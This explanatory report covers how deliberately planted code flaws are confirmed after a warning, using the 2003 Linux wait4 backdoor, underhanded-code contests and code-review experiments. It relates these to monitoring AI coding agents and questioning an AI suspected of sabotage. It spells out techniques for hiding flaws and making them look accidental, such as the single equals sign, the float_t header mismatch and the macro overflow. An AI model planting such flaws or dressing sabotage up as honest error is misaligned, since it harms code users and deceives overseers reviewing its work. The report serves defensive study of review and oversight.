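# Confirming deliberately hidden code flaws after they are flagged, and what this implies for detecting AI sabotage

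## What does it take to confirm a hidden flaw once someone has flagged it?

A planted flaw is a defect that someone has deliberately put into computer code. If it gives its author secret access or control, it is a backdoor. People have planted flaws for contests, for research and in real attacks. The better ones look like ordinary code or, at worst, mistakes, so even after a warning, someone has to find the lines responsible, work out what they do when the program runs, and decide whether the flaw was deliberate.

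In November 2003 an intruder tried to put a backdoor into Linux by adding two lines to its kernel, the core program that controls everything else on the machine. The attempt failed. The case is unusually easy to follow because the developers worked out what the lines did on a public mailing list, where every message was timestamped.

### One equals sign

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into compiled code, the instructions the machine runs, which people can read only with great effort. Each recorded change to a project's source code is a commit. An outsider who wants to change something sends a patch (on many sites now, a pull request), and somebody else reviews the code before accepting it, a step called code review. Automated checks do part of this work. Some compare files with a trusted copy,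 and others scan the code for constructions that often turn out to be mistakes.

The intruder's two lines went into a function called wait4, which a program calls to pause until another program has finished. They looked like a routine error check. In *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (Freedom to Tinker, 2013), the computer scientist Ed Felten explained that an expert glancing at the lines would probably take them to mean that wait4 returns an error if the caller has set a certain forbidden pair of options and is user zero. User zero is "root", the account that may do anything.

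In C, though, a comparison needs two equals signs, and the second condition had only one, which assigns a value. The line therefore made the caller root instead of testing whether it already was. Any program that called wait4 with that pair of options would have gained complete control of the computer. The attacker would first have needed to be able to run a program on the machine, as Jonathan Corbet noted in LWN's *Weekly Edition for November 13, 2003* (2003), correcting sites that had described the hole as open to the whole internet.

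Underhanded code looks innocent to a reader but does something harmful. It differs from obfuscated code, which a reviewer can reject simply because it is hard to read.

### From a mismatch to an explanation

The master copy of the kernel's source code was kept in BitKeeper, a system made by Larry McVoy's company BitMover. Some developers would not or could not use BitKeeper, so BitMover also published a copy in an older system, CVS. Changes made to the CVS copy did not automatically reach the master. Every night a script exported the code, computed checksums (short fingerprints of a file's contents) for the public copy and for BitMover's internal one, and sent an email if the two differed. On 5 November, the checksums for one file did not match.

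In the mailing-list thread *BK2CVS problem* (2003), McVoy reported that three entries in the file's log lacked the pointer that the export script attaches to every genuine change, and concluded that somebody had edited the public copy by hand. According to Freedom to Tinker, the missing pointer exposed the change, but by McVoy's own account the checksum comparison came first and the pointers helped to explain it. Neither check required anyone to understand what the new lines did. McVoy had announced new validation tools that August in *BK2CVS problem (fixed)* (2003), after some files in the CVS copy had turned out to be simply out of date. It is not clear whether those tools raised the November alarm, but they were meant to catch clerical faults, and the sabotage happened to produce the same symptom.

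McVoy first suspected the export program and spent part of the day testing it. At 20:45 UTC he told the list that someone had modified the CVS copy, that the file was now fixed, and that it was "not a big deal". A reader asked out of curiosity which lines had changed, and McVoy posted them at 22:23. Zwane Mwaikambo replied at 22:33, "That looks odd". At 22:48 Chad Kitching wrote that the code set the user number to zero and looked like an attempt to backdoor the kernel. McVoy agreed at 23:03, writing, "Good eyes, I missed that."

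The explanation came 25 minutes after other programmers could see the lines, and a little over two hours after the first public report. It is less certain how long the lines had been there. The log dates them to 16:22 on 4 November. Route Fifty's *Effort to compromise Linux kernel foiled* (2003), which quotes McVoy, puts the change at about 2 a.m. on 5 November and the discovery some four hours later. The log is not strong evidence either, because it came from the server the intruder had broken into. McVoy himself said that BitMover had found and corrected the problem in less than 24 hours.

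### Four tasks

Catching the backdoor in 2003 took at least four pieces of work, though people tend to speak of catching a backdoor as one event. Different people and one script did the work at different speeds.

**Noticing** that something is wrong was the script's part. It compared fingerprints and knew nothing about C.

**Locating** means finding the lines or the component responsible. In *Attempted attack on Linux kernel foiled* (2003), McVoy told the reporter Robert Lemos that finding the change took five minutes. That speed depended on having a clean copy to compare against. Without one, the two lines could have been anywhere in the source code of an entire operating system.

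**Confirming** a flaw means establishing that it is real and has the claimed effect. McVoy admitted that he failed to see the flaw, even though he had the two lines isolated in front of him and already knew that no legitimate process had produced them. He saw a procedural nuisance. In *How a backdoor in the Linux kernel was thwarted, from RISKS* (2003), the computer scientist Douglas Jones counted at least two very experienced programmers who looked at the code and saw only something slightly odd. That count may be one too high, because Mwaikambo wrote a few minutes after Kitching that he had meant "That looks odd" more as "that looks like fun", which suggests that he had seen the trick.

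Nobody in the thread posted a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers a flaw when run. The flaw was only two lines long, and reading them was enough, at least for kernel developers. Felten's 2013 post explained the flaw, but readers in the comments still argued about whether an assignment inside a condition takes effect, and one had the logic of the condition backwards until another corrected the mistake.

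Some automated checks could also have flagged the line. Jones noted that the checking tools of the day were good at finding assignments inside conditions, and that the coding rules for American voting machines forbade them. Such a tool can identify a suspicious construction, but it doesn't show whether the construction is harmful where it appears. Jones added that a capable attacker would have followed the coding rules.

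**Establishing intent** means showing that somebody put the flaw there on purpose. The Linux backdoor used one equals sign instead of two, which is among the most common mistakes in C. In Kevin Poulsen's *Thwarted Linux backdoor hints at smarter hacks* (2003), the security consultant Ryan Russell said the result was "indistinguishable from an accidental bug" unless one looked into how it got in. Most of the evidence of intent came from doing that. Nobody had a legitimate reason to edit the CVS copy by hand, the log named a kernel developer who denied making the change, and nobody came forward when McVoy asked.

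The code itself also offered some evidence. Kitching noticed that the next line of the function overwrote the error value that the new lines appeared to set. Even if corrected to a proper comparison, the "check" would have accomplished nothing, so it is hard to see what honest purpose it could have served. McVoy argued to Poulsen that the author must have known the kernel well to pick two options that cause no error together and that programs do not normally combine. Tomas Szepe pointed out to the list that extra parentheses would keep the compiler from issuing a warning, but this was weaker evidence than it seemed because, as a reader of Felten's post noted, C requires parentheses in that position anyway.

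A few of Felten's readers still blamed carelessness, suggesting that a tired developer with administrator access had skipped the approval process. That is possible, but it doesn't explain the false name in the log or the check with no function.

Investigators can establish that a flaw was deliberate without identifying who planted it. Route Fifty reported that the break-in seemed to have come from a university computer that a third party had compromised. Ten years later, Freedom to Tinker still could not name a culprit and expected that no one ever would. The official catalogue of software vulnerabilities nevertheless lists the change as a backdoor, and Debian's *CVE-2003-1161* adds that no release ever contained it.

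The evidence about intent, unlike the evidence about effect, also depended on how the lines reached the kernel. McVoy thought that a developer working from the CVS copy could have picked up the two lines unawares and sent them to Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, inside an honest patch. Torvalds told the list that there was no route into a release, since the people who merged code directly did not use CVS, and patches to core files that reached him by email got a read-through and needed an explanation. That is reassuring about direct merges but less so about emailed patches, because McVoy had just read the lines through himself without catching the flaw. If the lines had arrived in an emailed patch, their effect on wait4 would have been the same, and anyone could have confirmed it by the same reading, but the record would have led to an innocent person with a plausible typing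 error.

### Four grades of flag

How much of this work remains after an alarm depends on how much the alarm already contains. A flag, meaning any warning that code may be flawed, can be anything from a vague allegation to a working demonstration. It helps to sort flags into four grades:

1. **"Something in this system is wrong."** The person who receives this has to do everything: locate the flaw, confirm it, establish intent. They may also search for a long time and find nothing, without learning whether the flag was a false alarm or the search was poor. The first sign of the xz backdoor of 2024, logins that took slightly too long, was of this grade.
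2. **"This file or change is wrong."** The search now has an edge. What remains is to read everything inside it and explain it.
3. **"This line is wrong, for this reason."** The flag has become an argument, and the checker's job is to test the argument.
4. **"Run this and watch it fail."** The flag comes with a proof of concept. The checker runs it, and then makes sure that the failure comes from the code in question and not from the way someone set up the test.

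The grades are this report's own, not an established scale, and every later case gets one. They describe what a flag contains, not whether it is true. BitMover's checksum alarm was a grade-two flag. Kitching's message, about two hours after McVoy passed the alarm on to the list, raised it to grade three, the highest grade it reached in public.

None of the four grades covers intent. A program that reliably gains root access through wait4 would prove what the flaw does, but it would work equally well if the flaw were an honest mistake.

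Grade three is less secure than it sounds, because a flag can correctly identify code as malicious but give the wrong reason. *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* (2020), by David Wheeler, a security researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, examines the entries to an early contest in underhanded code. Wheeler knew that every program was malicious and had the organisers' short explanation of each trick, but still found that the responsible lines could be hard to locate. In four cases the explanation was wrong or misleading, or the attack code was missing. Someone who checked only the stated reason in such a case might well have cleared a malicious program.

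### Why the question matters for AI

In 2003 a person wrote the bad lines, a script flagged them, and people worked out what they did. AI models now write much of the code and do a growing share of the flagging. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company's average engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers then approved. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cautions that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

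*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI also uses a language model to raise alarms, by monitoring its internal coding agents' sessions and passing suspicious cases to people. An alarm about an agent's session is likely to start at grade one or two, with most of the work of confirming it still to do. However, the monitor has access to the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, and that reasoning is evidence about intent that nobody had for the intruder of 2003.

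Someone must still decide which flagged flaws are real, and the people who would do this are short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had ordered them to double output with AI. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Each reviewer's load doubled, automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The company was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may not have changed as much yet. Evidence from projects outside companies is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review, and another, of 278,790 review conversations, in which people who reviewed AI-written code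 went through 11.8% more rounds than they did for human-written code.

He and colleagues also found that the share of changes developers later had to undo stayed flat. This may be a sign that thinner review did not let through more ordinary mistakes, but the measure misses planted flaws that nobody has noticed, because developers undo a change when they notice something wrong with it. Much of the hope of overseeing AI with AI depends on checking a flagged flaw being easier than finding it. In 2003 that was true for Kitching, who needed at most 25 minutes, but not for McVoy, who had had the lines for longer.

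## What do the underhanded and obfuscated code contests show?

The intruder of 2003 never explained the two lines, so the kernel developers had to work out the trick alone. Programmers have also been planting flaws in code for contests since 2004, and most of them submit an explanation with their entry. A contest judge knows from the start that the program is malicious and roughly what harm it does, but not how. This is a grade-two flag with almost no chance of a false alarm, although one did occur, and the entrant's explanation raises it to grade three. The judges have published many remarks about how well they did at finding the flaws, but none of them seems to have tracked how long it took.

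### From ballots to warheads

Daniel Horn ran the first of these contests, Obfuscated V, in the autumn of 2004. He wanted to raise doubts about the security of voting machines, according to *International contest asks hackers to write 'evil' code* (2015). Entrants wrote a short program that miscounted votes. In one category, the program miscounted only on election day. Despite the contest's name, the entries were underhanded rather than obfuscated code, because the scoring favoured programs that looked correct.

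One of the entrants, Scott Craver, who teaches information security at Binghamton University, founded the Underhanded C Contest the next year. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. In its *FAQ*, he recalls being impressed that a program that only counts characters could fail on one specific day, so that nobody would notice in testing.

Each round of the Underhanded C Contest set an ordinary programming task and a harmful behavior to hide in it. In 2006, the program had to count words but run absurdly slowly on a competitor's operating system (Shostack + Friends Blog, *2nd Underhanded C Contest Begins*, 2006). In 2009, it had to route airline luggage but let a check-in clerk lose a bag by typing the right comment. Short, readable programs scored higher because, according to the contest's *The 2005 challenge*, people trust a small program more than a large one, which has more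 places to hide something.

Other organisers copied the format. Adam Caudill and Taylor Hornby started the Underhanded Crypto Contest, which focused on flaws in encryption and ran from 2014 to 2018. A JavaScript contest in 2015 drew 40 entries, 34 of them valid. A Rust contest announced in 2016 never posted a winner. The most useful may have been the 2017 contest for Solidity, a language for programs that run on a blockchain. Wheeler reports that Solidity's developers studied the entries and then changed the language and its compiler, so that some of the constructions they used now trigger a warning.

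### Points for an alibi

In the Underhanded C Contest, Craver rewarded entrants for hiding a flaw and for making it look innocent if found. The 2008 rules gave a bonus to any flaw that, on discovery, would pass for "an innocent bug rather than deliberate miscoding". The 2009 rules asked for something that could pass as a beginner's mistake.

The 2014 rules of the Underhanded C Contest illustrate why a hidden flaw also needs an innocent explanation. That year's imaginary programmer worked for a social media site that was secretly passing messages to the government, and had to let users find out that they were under surveillance. Anyone caught doing that on purpose would be in serious trouble, and an insider has to go on working at the company after the flaw is discovered. The contest therefore rewarded entrants for making the last of the four tasks that follow an alarm, establishing intent,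 as hard as they could, even for a reviewer who had already completed the other three.

One runner-up in the 2009 Underhanded C Contest compares pieces of text with a home-made function that contains several unnecessary terms. The judge writes in *The 2009 challenge* that these terms fool the eye and make the code look "just amateurish enough" for the bug to pass as a student's error. In 2003, by contrast, Chad Kitching took a superfluous check that accomplished nothing as a sign of malice. Both readings are reasonable, which is a good reason not to judge intent from clumsy code alone.

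John Meacham won the 2008 round with a program that blacked out part of an image but left traces of what had been there. He commented under the results that the program's odd way of processing the file avoided a problem with a standard C function, and that a version without the leak would have been more complicated or buggy. He could therefore have given an investigator a sensible technical reason for writing it that way, which is a better excuse than clumsiness.

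Still, the deniability of these entries was only the opinion of judges who knew that every flaw was deliberate. Nobody mixed the entries with honest mistakes and asked experienced programmers to tell them apart, so the contests don't show how often the flaws would have passed as accidental.

### One sentence was enough

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works against nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, sponsored the 2015 round. In the contest's scenario, two countries have agreed to destroy warheads, and each wants proof that the other is scrapping real ones. A gamma-ray scan of a warhead would show whether it was real but would also reveal secrets of its design. The countries therefore agree to use a program that compares the scan with one from a reference warhead and reports only whether they match. Entrants had to write the comparison so that it generally worked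 correctly but accepted a fake under conditions the inspected country could create.

Linus Åkesson won the 2015 Underhanded C Contest with a 66-line program. Åkesson (2016) published the program in *Faking Fissile Material* and invited readers to look for the flaw before opening a separate document with the answer. Craver (2016) explained the flaw publicly in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*.

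C programmers often put shared definitions in a header, a file that other files include. Åkesson's header defines a number type called float_t as 8 bytes long, while the standard mathematics header, math.h, defines it as 4 bytes by default. One file of the program includes Åkesson's header and another includes math.h. Neither includes both, so the two definitions never clash. The first file stores the scan as 8-byte numbers and passes it to a comparison function in the second file, which reads the same memory as 4-byte numbers.

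A scan is a row of whole numbers, each the count of gamma rays in one energy band. The values below are a made-up example with six bands, calculated from the standard way computers encode such numbers.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by the first file | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
| Read by the comparison | 2.56 | 0 | 3.39 | 0 | 4.48 | 0 |

Each stored 8-byte number is read as two numbers. The comparison function therefore reads six numbers, as it should, but they cover only the first three of the six bands. The second half of an 8-byte number is empty for whole numbers below about a million, so it is read as zero and does not affect the result. The first halves are read as values that are in the right order but much too close together. For example, counts of 10 and 1000 are read as 2.56 and 4.48.

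A warhead with most of its fissile material removed can therefore look much like a complete one. An earlier check would reject a scan with too little total energy, but other material can make up the shortfall by radiating in the upper bands, which the comparison ignores. Craver noted that nothing else in the program is even slightly unusual.

The whole flaw is that two files take float_t from different headers, so one stores 8-byte numbers that the other reads as 4-byte numbers. This is close to an ideal grade-three flag because a C programmer can confirm it by checking which header each file includes, or by printing the size of float_t in both. Neither check requires knowledge of gamma rays or guesses about what the author intended.

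People can still get the reason slightly wrong. Wheeler quotes a summary by Elaine Ou, who wrote that Åkesson's header overrides the standard definition. Craver had pointed out that it overrides nothing, because no file includes both headers. Ou then describes the mismatch correctly, so the error does little harm, but a checker who took "overrides" literally would look for a file that includes both headers and not find one.

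Confirming the mismatch also does not confirm the threat. Åkesson thought readers were less likely to work out how someone could exploit the flaw than to spot it. Several runners-up had real bugs that only a physically implausible scan would have triggered. Programmers could not settle whether an inspected country could tamper with the computer, so Craver relied on inspection experts for that question. He postponed the results by about two weeks so that the sponsor could review the entries from an inspector's point of view. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* adds that no standards existed for reviewing arms-control software, so a real inspector would have had no agreed procedure to follow.

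### Eight steps were needed

Karen Pease's winning entry from 2014, when the challenge involved secret surveillance, is much harder to explain. The Underhanded C Contest's *Review of the 2014 Challenge* uses eight numbered steps to explain it.

The program keeps an audit record of each message it copies for the government, and it tests whether the current year is a leap year as it does so. The test looks like a function but is a macro, text that the compiler pastes in wherever the macro's name appears, so code placed inside its brackets can run up to three times. Pease put a second macro there, which checks the clock and then writes to the audit record. The clock check overwrites the memory that holds today's date and sets the year to zero. With a year of zero, the leap-year test goes through all three of its conditions, so the program writes the year three times instead of once. The audit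 record has room for only four entries, and it overflows into the neighbouring memory, which holds the address for further writing. The final entry therefore lands in the user's own account data and resets the date the user joined the site, which a user who knows what to look for can see.

Slashdot's *2014 Underhanded C Contest Winners Announced* says in one sentence that the entry tricks a poorly protected macro into running the same code several times. That is correct, and a programmer could confirm it about as easily as Åkesson's mismatch, but it would only show that the audit log is sloppy. Explaining how the secret leaks requires confirming several further claims, most of them about how memory is laid out or what a library function does internally. Someone who stopped after confirming the first claim would probably file an ordinary bug report and never learn that the program had been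 leaking the secret to users.

The comparison suggests that a program's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to confirm a flaw. The number of steps between the faulty line and the harm matters more, because the checker has to get every step right.

### The judges had trouble too

Craver and his fellow judges were experienced readers of this kind of code, yet they admitted they were unsure about some entries. In the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2013 Challenge*, the judge wrote that one submission "still has me confused" after working through it, and then gave a detailed and apparently sound account of it. In 2007 the judges described "a pair of flaws" in another entry and added "unless we missed some".

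One of the 2014 entries was very short and easy to read. The judge knew the entry had a flaw but spent "some time" staring at the file without finding it, because the flaw was elsewhere. A comment at the top of the file mentioned a separate function, left out of the listing, that would save the user's profile picture from a web address. A user who could watch for requests to that address would know when the site was copying messages.

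The quality of the explanation also mattered. The 2008 round drew more than 100 entries, and Craver (2009), in *2008 Winners*, wrote that working out what they all did "wasn't easy". He called his own explanation of Meacham's winning program lousy and sent readers to Meacham's blog, where one of them found the explanation "infinitely easier to understand". Some entrants in 2013 supplied no hints, so the judges had at best a grade-two flag. Even showing people where the flaw is doesn't always help. Hackaday's *Code So Sneaky You Have To Explain It* printed the key lines of a 2014 entry beside a corrected version, but readers in the comments still disagreed about where the error was.

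The closest any of these published results comes to measuring how long anyone spent reading the entries is the phrase "some time". The dates the organisers recorded are dates of publication. The winners of the 2009 round appeared on 1 April 2013, and Craver (2013), in *2009 Winners!*, apologised for an "incomprehensibly long delay". The results of the 2013 round followed in September 2014. The first crypto contest closed in December 2014 with 16 entries, according to slides from the Underhanded Crypto Contest. It announced two winners the following March, two months late, as Caudill (2015) admitted in *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest*. People with other jobs ran these contests, so dividing the weeks by the number of entries would not show how long anyone spent reading.

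The 2015 rules could have produced better evidence. Entrants had to put their explanation in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code "in complete ignorance of your approach". But the judges did not publish a record of which flaws they found before opening that file, which would have allowed a small comparison between finding flaws and confirming them, with the same people and the same programs.

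The contests didn't measure how often reviewers miss a planted flaw either, because every program contained one and the judges knew it. Reviewers with no reason for suspicion might have passed far more of the programs, and suspicious reviewers might have flagged many honest programs if any had been included. The published entries are also mostly winners and runners-up, so they are better evidence of what the best entrants could do than of what a typical attempt looks like. They are also tiny, with several winners under 100 lines, whereas the wait4 backdoor was in an operating system.

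### Wheeler's forty vote counters

Wheeler's study is the closest to a systematic test of contest entries. He wanted to know whether simple precautions would expose underhanded code. He collected examples from all the contests, but when he wrote, he had not received the complete set of Underhanded C entries he had asked for. He therefore used Obfuscated V, whose organiser had put every scored program online. This gave him 40 samples, including two of his own entries from 2004.

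He read each entry, identified the lines responsible, and chose five countermeasures partly based on what he saw. The totals below add up his results for each entry. They overlap because more than one countermeasure worked against some entries.

| Countermeasure | How Wheeler assessed it | Entries exposed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler warnings, with many switched on | Ran the compiler gcc on every entry | 15 |
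| Strict limits on macros | Judged from the code | 9 |
| A ban on names that confuse the letters l and O with the digits 1 and 0 | Judged from the code | 8 |
| A memory checker, which watches a running program for access outside the proper bounds | Predicted, without running it on every entry | 5 |
| An editor that colours comments, plus automatic reformatting of them | Judged from the code | 2 |

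Of the 40 entries, 30 (75%) were exposed by at least one of the five. The compiler, gcc, should have warned about one more but did not, and Wheeler reported the defect to its developers. He thought six of the other nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer anyway. The remaining three (7.5%) were neither suspicious nor detectable by these means, and he proposed further checks for them.

This is an encouraging result for such simple measures, but the evidence for the 75% is weaker than it looks. The compiler was the only tool that Wheeler ran on every sample, and it accounts for half of the 30. The other half depends on his judgement that a rule would have caught the flaw, made when he already knew where the flaw was. He anticipated the complaint that this was unfair and answered that he only meant to show that simple measures can often work, which he did.

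Knowing the answers also helped Wheeler interpret the compiler's warnings. Many of the entries contained unrelated, honest mistakes, and gcc correctly warned about those too. Wheeler counted a warning only if it led directly to the planted flaw. A reviewer without the answers would have had to check all the warnings, and even the relevant one would have shown only that a line was faulty, not that anyone meant harm by it. Wheeler did not run the same measures on honest vote-counting programs, so his study gives no false alarm rate.

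The samples are fairly easy. They all date from 2004 and do one simple job in C or the related language C++. Thirty-one of them belong to the category that could miscount on any day, and Wheeler notes that good tests would expose all of those without anyone reading the code. One of the 40 did not seem to miscount at all when he tried it. Later entrants also learned to avoid compiler warnings, the first row of the table. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *This year's challenge*, every entry honoured in the 2007 round survived them. If Wheeler had received the Underhanded C entries, his percentage would probably have been lower.

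According to one of the four faulty explanations that Wheeler came across, the program swapped a letter O for a zero. It does so on line 112, but the miscount comes from an unnecessary arithmetic operation in four other lines. Anyone who trusted the explanation would have corrected the O and left the miscount in place. This would be a wrong-site repair, in which the reviewer rightly rejects the code but edits the wrong part, so the planted flaw still works. Another explanation was "gets instead of equals". C has a function called gets, but the program never uses it, and Wheeler concluded that the organiser probably meant the everyday word.

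The other two explanations described attacks that were not in the published source code. One program was harmless unless it was compiled with a particular option, and the contest had not kept the exact command. The other contained no attack and appeared to count correctly, although every program in the collection was supposed to have one. This false alarm was still there when Wheeler examined the collection more than a decade later.

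Wheeler found the flaws easier to see as he went on. He suspected that reading underhanded code makes people better at spotting them, and suggested that reviewers of critical software practise on contest entries. But he acknowledged that he had worked through the list roughly from the hardest entries to the easiest, so his impression is weak evidence that such practice helps. Craver's judges also had the advantage of repetition, since many of the 2008 entries used one of a few standard approaches and about a third of the 2015 entries relied on the same trick.

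### When the checker needs to be a specialist

Wheeler left the crypto contest out of his count. Entries in the other contests mostly exploited features of the programming language, which a compiler or a careful programmer can check. Many of the winning crypto entries used highly technical weaknesses in the encryption method itself. Such a program may do exactly what a reader of the code thinks it does and still be unsafe because the method is flawed. Wheeler concluded that specialists have to review code in such fields in depth.

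He had not studied the crypto entries in detail, so he was inferring this from the kind of flaw that won, not from a test of who could find it. The inference is still hard to dispute. The one-sentence explanation of Åkesson's program works because every C programmer knows what 4-byte and 8-byte numbers are. An explanation of a weak encryption scheme might be just as short, yet most programmers would be unable to tell whether it was true. They would have a grade-three flag but no way to test its argument, so they would have to trust the person who raised it or find a cryptographer.

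### Code that nobody can read

Craver described his contest as in many ways the exact opposite of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC). IOCCC entrants openly try to write programs that are as baffling as possible, and the programs don't have to do any harm. The IOCCC's *Twenty Ninth International Obfuscated C Code Contest* lists 22 winners for the 2025 round, including a Game Boy emulator and a generator of ocean sounds.

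Wheeler excluded obfuscated code from his study because it is visibly suspicious. The line between obfuscated and underhanded code is not sharp, though. Entries in the Obfuscated V contest were supposed to look innocent, but he judged 15 of the 40 suspicious on sight, whether or not a reader could tell what was wrong with them.

Obfuscated code, however, can be hard to understand even with help. The IOCCC publishes each winning program with a write-up and remarks from its author. It also sets visitors "fun challenges", which ask them to work out what a particular entry does, and recommends trying them after reading the write-up and the source code. The organisers evidently expect much to remain unclear after the author has explained it. They had a similar experience when drafting write-ups for the 2025 finalists, which gave them a new appreciation of several programs that had already passed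 earlier rounds of judging. Again, there is no record of how long people take to solve the puzzles.

A project that receives such code as a patch can refuse it without working out what it does or whether the author was malicious or just showing off. But if the code is already running on other people's machines, somebody has to work out what it has been doing, however unpleasant it is to read.

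## How well do people find planted flaws when told to look for them?

The contests produced no count of how many planted flaws readers miss, but a handful of experiments have partly measured this. In most of them, researchers planted one or more flaws in a fairly small program and controlled what the reviewers knew about it.

Careful reading is often the only way to find planted flaws. *ROSA* (2025), which presents an automatic tool for finding backdoors, notes that auditing software for them is so hard that people either skip it or need an expert to inspect the code at length.

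### What a general warning adds

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues tested the same people before and after a warning. They recruited 146 participants online. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Each participant reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Before the warning, the researchers said only that they wanted to improve code review.

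The change contained one of two security flaws, chosen at random. For 80 participants it was an SQL injection, the textbook example of a security flaw. The program pastes a user's input straight into a database query, so an attacker can type text that alters the query. The other 66 got a less well-known flaw with the same root cause. The program accepted a number without checking its range, and a user could profit by entering a negative one. The researchers did not disguise either flaw, and everything a reader needed to spot it was on the screen.

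Without a warning, 52 of the 80 people (65%) found the SQL injection and 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This was a true grade-two flag. Of the 80 people across both groups who had missed their flaw, 20 found it on the second reading. The warning worked much better for the SQL injection, which 13 of 28 people now found, than for the unchecked number, which 7 of 52 did. In the end, 19% of the first group and 68% of the second had not found their flaw, even though they knew it was somewhere in about 140 lines.

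The experiment had no group that reviewed the code again without a warning, so some of the 20 might have succeeded just because they read it twice. But the participants' explanations suggest that the warning mattered. The most common was that they had needed a reminder to think about security. One wrote that "in the second review I was actively looking for security flaws". A few said that they had noticed the SQL injection the first time but had not been confident that it was a problem, so the warning helped them confirm the flaw rather than find it.

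The warning also led some people to the wrong flaw. To check whether participants were making an effort, the researchers had planted an ordinary bug in the same change, a mistake in handling an unusual case. Eight of the people who never found the unchecked number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. On a real project they might have fixed the bug and closed the alarm, which would have been a wrong-site repair. Across all participants, those who found the ordinary bug were not significantly more or less likely to find the vulnerability, so this confusion probably doesn't explain most of the misses. It is still a weakness of vague warnings in general, because most code has something wrong with it, and a reviewer who knows only that a change is faulty can't tell whether the fault they found is the one that caused the alarm.

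In a second experiment, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave the prompt before the review and included a comparison group that got no prompt. The 150 participants read 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the failed query, with the user's personal details, to a log file. The program also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

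Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instructions, one found the log leak and seven found the use of MD5. The researchers told the other 117 that they were interested in security issues and gave them a definition of a vulnerability. Of these, 54 (46%) found the log leak and 73 (62%) found MD5.

Reviewers found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with it, or about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning finds divided by misses.

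The instruction was weaker than a flag, because nobody had claimed that anything was wrong with the code. It appears more effective than the 2021 warning, but the comparison is biased against the warning, which went to people who had already missed their flaw once, and the flaws were different. The main analysis counts only the two planted flaws, so it is unclear whether the instruction also led people to report more harmless code as dangerous.

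The uninstructed group's explanations show how much depended on what people happened to know. The only participant in that group who found the log leak worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. A participant who missed the leak said they had focused on the code's structure and readability, and added, "I would probably have missed that one anyways."

### Saying what to look for, or where

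Two of the three instructed groups in the 2022 experiment also got a security checklist. One version had 22 questions, adapted from a longer list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security. Two of the questions pointed to the planted flaws. The other version had seven questions, all relevant to the code under review. The researchers asked people to answer every question, and the software warned them if they skipped one.

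The checklists made almost no difference. In each of the three groups, 46% of reviewers found the log leak. For MD5, the shares were 61% with the bare instruction, 57% with the long checklist and 68% with the short one, and the gap between 61% and 68% is three people. Groups of about 40 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. But if the reviewers' main problem were that they don't think of the right questions, a list of seven questions that includes the right two should have helped a great deal.

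It seems more likely that many of the reviewers could not answer the questions. Among those who got the bare instruction and missed MD5, most who gave a reason said they lacked knowledge or experience. A reviewer who believes MD5 is safe can read a question about weak cryptography, look at the right line and see no problem, so closer attention or a longer list of questions would not help.

However, a checklist question is weaker than a warning because it only raises the possibility that the code has a certain kind of problem. No group in either experiment was warned that a flaw of a named type was definitely present, so the results don't show how much such a warning would help.

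Reviewers can also be told where to look for the flaw. Ka-Ping Yee and the computer scientist David Wagner did this in a study of Pvote, a voting program that Yee had written to be as secure and as easy to verify as possible. They later added a bug and asked reviewers to find it. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's description of the task. The reviewers knew that one file had at least one bug within a marked region of 100 lines. They also had a detailed written argument that the original program was secure. Yee and Wagner had picked a bug that the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast some votes for every candidate and check the totals, would not catch.

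This was a grade-two flag with an unusually tight boundary on where the bug could be, but Wagner also supplied the rest of the program because a reader might need to understand how the parts interact. Explaining the wait4 backdoor in Linux required only two lines of code and a knowledge of C, while a reviewer of Pvote also had to know what the program was supposed to do to recognize a flaw in the 100 lines.

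The reviewers could also question Yee and Wagner, who had planted the bug and told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, Yee and Wagner promised to answer truthfully any factual question that the reviewers could have checked mechanically or in an independent source, such as how the programming language works or what the program does when it runs. The promise did not cover questions about what a line was for. The same rule would suit someone who questions an AI model about code it may have sabotaged.

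Wagner posted the task as a Christmas puzzle and asked readers to keep their solutions private. The post gives no results, so it is more useful as a design for such a test than as evidence of how well reviewers find planted flaws.

### Experience is a poor guide

*Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a study in which researchers hired 30 people to review the security of a content management system, the kind of program that runs a website. The system had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types, and no reviewer found all seven. Effectiveness was low overall and varied widely among reviewers, and it did not correlate with experience or education.

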